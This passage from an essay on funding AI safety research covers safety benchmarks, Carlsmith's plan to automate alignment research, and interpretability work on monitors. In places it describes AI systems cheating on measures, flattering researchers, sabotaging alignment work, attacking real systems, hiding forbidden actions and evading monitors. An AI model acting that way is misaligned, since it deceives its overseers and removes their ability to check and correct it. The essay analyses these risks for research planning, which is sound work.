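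The figures describe models from early 2024 and earlier, and the situation has changed. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models will use dangerous tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general ability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 newer models. The three benchmarks that covered enough models to compare ranked the same 18 models differently. One of the three, R-Judge, also has a more basic flaw, since a program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored higher than five of the 21 real models with valid results. Among seven models, scores on two of the benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off, but it disappeared when 18 models were compared.

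*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found the same pattern across 56 benchmarks. Tests of the same capability mostly ranked models similarly, but tests of the same safety concept did not. The safety tests may still be sound, since a concept such as fairness may have several separate parts. But their disagreement makes a low correlation with capability weaker evidence that a safety benchmark is good. A benchmark that scored models at random would also have a correlation of about zero. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show a benchmark is good.

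Correlations across models also mix the effect of scale with the effect of each company's safety efforts. Running the 2024 benchmarks on today's models would test the advice more fairly. If sycophancy had faded without special effort, or truthfulness had worsened, the correlations would have been a bad guide to funding.

This advice conflicts with *The Sweet Lesson* over whether to fund debate research. Michael's and Khan's groups both used questions from QuALITY, which has one of the highest correlations in the table. Ren and colleagues regard much research of this kind as mislabeled capabilities work, while someone who wants methods that use compute would fund it. The case for funding seems stronger here, because the experiments compared judges with and without debate, and a more capable model's higher score on QuALITY can't by itself produce that difference. Ren and colleagues accept that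 researchers can hold the model constant, but warn that others soon ignore such rules when a benchmark becomes popular. They also value techniques that make safety rise with scale, which is close to what *The Sweet Lesson* recommends.

### Research that AI can do and people can check

AI systems may soon do much of the research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2025 that researchers should first aim to build an AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. He reasoned that this is no harder than aligning a superintelligence and could be much easier, and that the AI would then do the remaining alignment research far faster than people could.

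Automating safety research works only if people can tell good research from bad. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people judge it. The first kind has a number to improve, such as how often a model cheats. The second is ordinary science, which people judge by experiments, predictions and mathematics, and their record there is fairly good. The third is conceptual research, such as devising threat models or overall safety strategies. People judge it by thinking and arguing but never get to see the answer, and their record is much weaker. Carlsmith would automate the checkable research first, then have the automated researchers run huge numbers of experiments on how to supervise the conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that building expert-level AI researchers won't take major conceptual advances.

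The boundary between conceptual and empirical research can move. Carlsmith counts the original debate proposal as conceptual, but other researchers were testing it within a few years. He also doubts that debate can make up for every gap in the judges' knowledge, since a crowd of untrained people probably couldn't judge new work in string theory however well two AIs argued about it.

Language models now write machine-checked proofs cheaply but often make mistakes in statistical programs, which are harder to check. Both results fit Carlsmith's account.

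The implications for grants today are less clear. If AI will soon do checkable research at low cost, paying people to do it now may be a poor use of money. ARIA dropped its specialised machine learning project for roughly this reason. Funders might do better to back tools that make more research checkable, or the conceptual work that AI can't yet be trusted to do. A funder could therefore agree with everything Carlsmith says about automation and still reject a proposal to write proofs by hand.

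Carlsmith lists many ways the plan could fail. The AI might cheat on the measure, tell researchers what they want to hear or deliberately sabotage the work. Alignment is also a young field with few good examples to learn from, and developers might not spend enough time or computing power on it. Soares thinks AI researchers will speed up capabilities long before they help with alignment. Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that developers also need good evaluation for capabilities, which gives them a commercial reason to solve many of the same problems.

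Barak objects that there won't be a gap between the arrival of expert AI researchers and the wide use of powerful agents. He also doesn't expect a single brilliant idea to solve the problem. He thinks safety will need many layers of defence, some of which people have to build in advance. In 1996 researchers already knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that data hasn't changed, but many systems still used it in 2020. A discovery by an AI researcher could take as long to reach the systems that need it. Barak therefore wants developers to devote a fixed share of their compute to safety throughout. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) he still denied that alignment was good enough for AI to take over the research, and called for ways to use more compute to improve honesty, monitoring and the control of many agents at once.

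The best evidence against Carlsmith's plan would be automated researchers that kept improving on measurable tasks while people got no better at judging the AIs' conceptual work. That would mean the easier, measurable research wasn't helping people with the harder task of judging conceptual work.

### Research that pays off soon

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete explanation had proved difficult, while work on tools that turn a model's activations into text was going well. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though it doesn't consider them reliable enough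 to be its main defence.

Lindsey also gives reasons to hurry. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers who rely on reading a model's written reasoning may therefore catch less. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why.

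Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, had already made a similar change, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team now picks tasks on current models where experiments can show whether a method helps. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the decision, Nanda cites Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested. Barak had argued in January 2025 that alignment didn't require complete explanations. He suspected that models' real workings were messy, so any description simple enough to understand would be wrong too often to rely on. He still expected interpretability to help with diagnosis, such as finding out which of two training methods leads to more deception.

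The company Goodfire has published results suggesting that the old goal may be closer than it looked. According to the summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), most neurons in the models studied have one identifiable function, and removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in one type of model raised its loss by only 2.9 per cent. Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether this holds for those companies' models. Researchers could also know what each neuron does without knowing what billions of them do together. But if researchers can build on these results to predict how a large model will behave on unfamiliar inputs, Anthropic and Google DeepMind will have moved away from the old goal too early.

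The 18-month horizon counts most against proposals like ARC's, which might need many years and has so far produced results only for small models. Lindsey's reasoning supports spending the money on better monitors. Soares's reasoning supports ARC, because a monitor that works on today's models might fail on the first one able to evade it. The choice depends partly on how soon AI systems become that capable and partly on whether monitors stay useful. Proof assistants would have failed an 18-month test for most of their history, but a safety theory has to be ready in time for the systems it is meant to protect people from.
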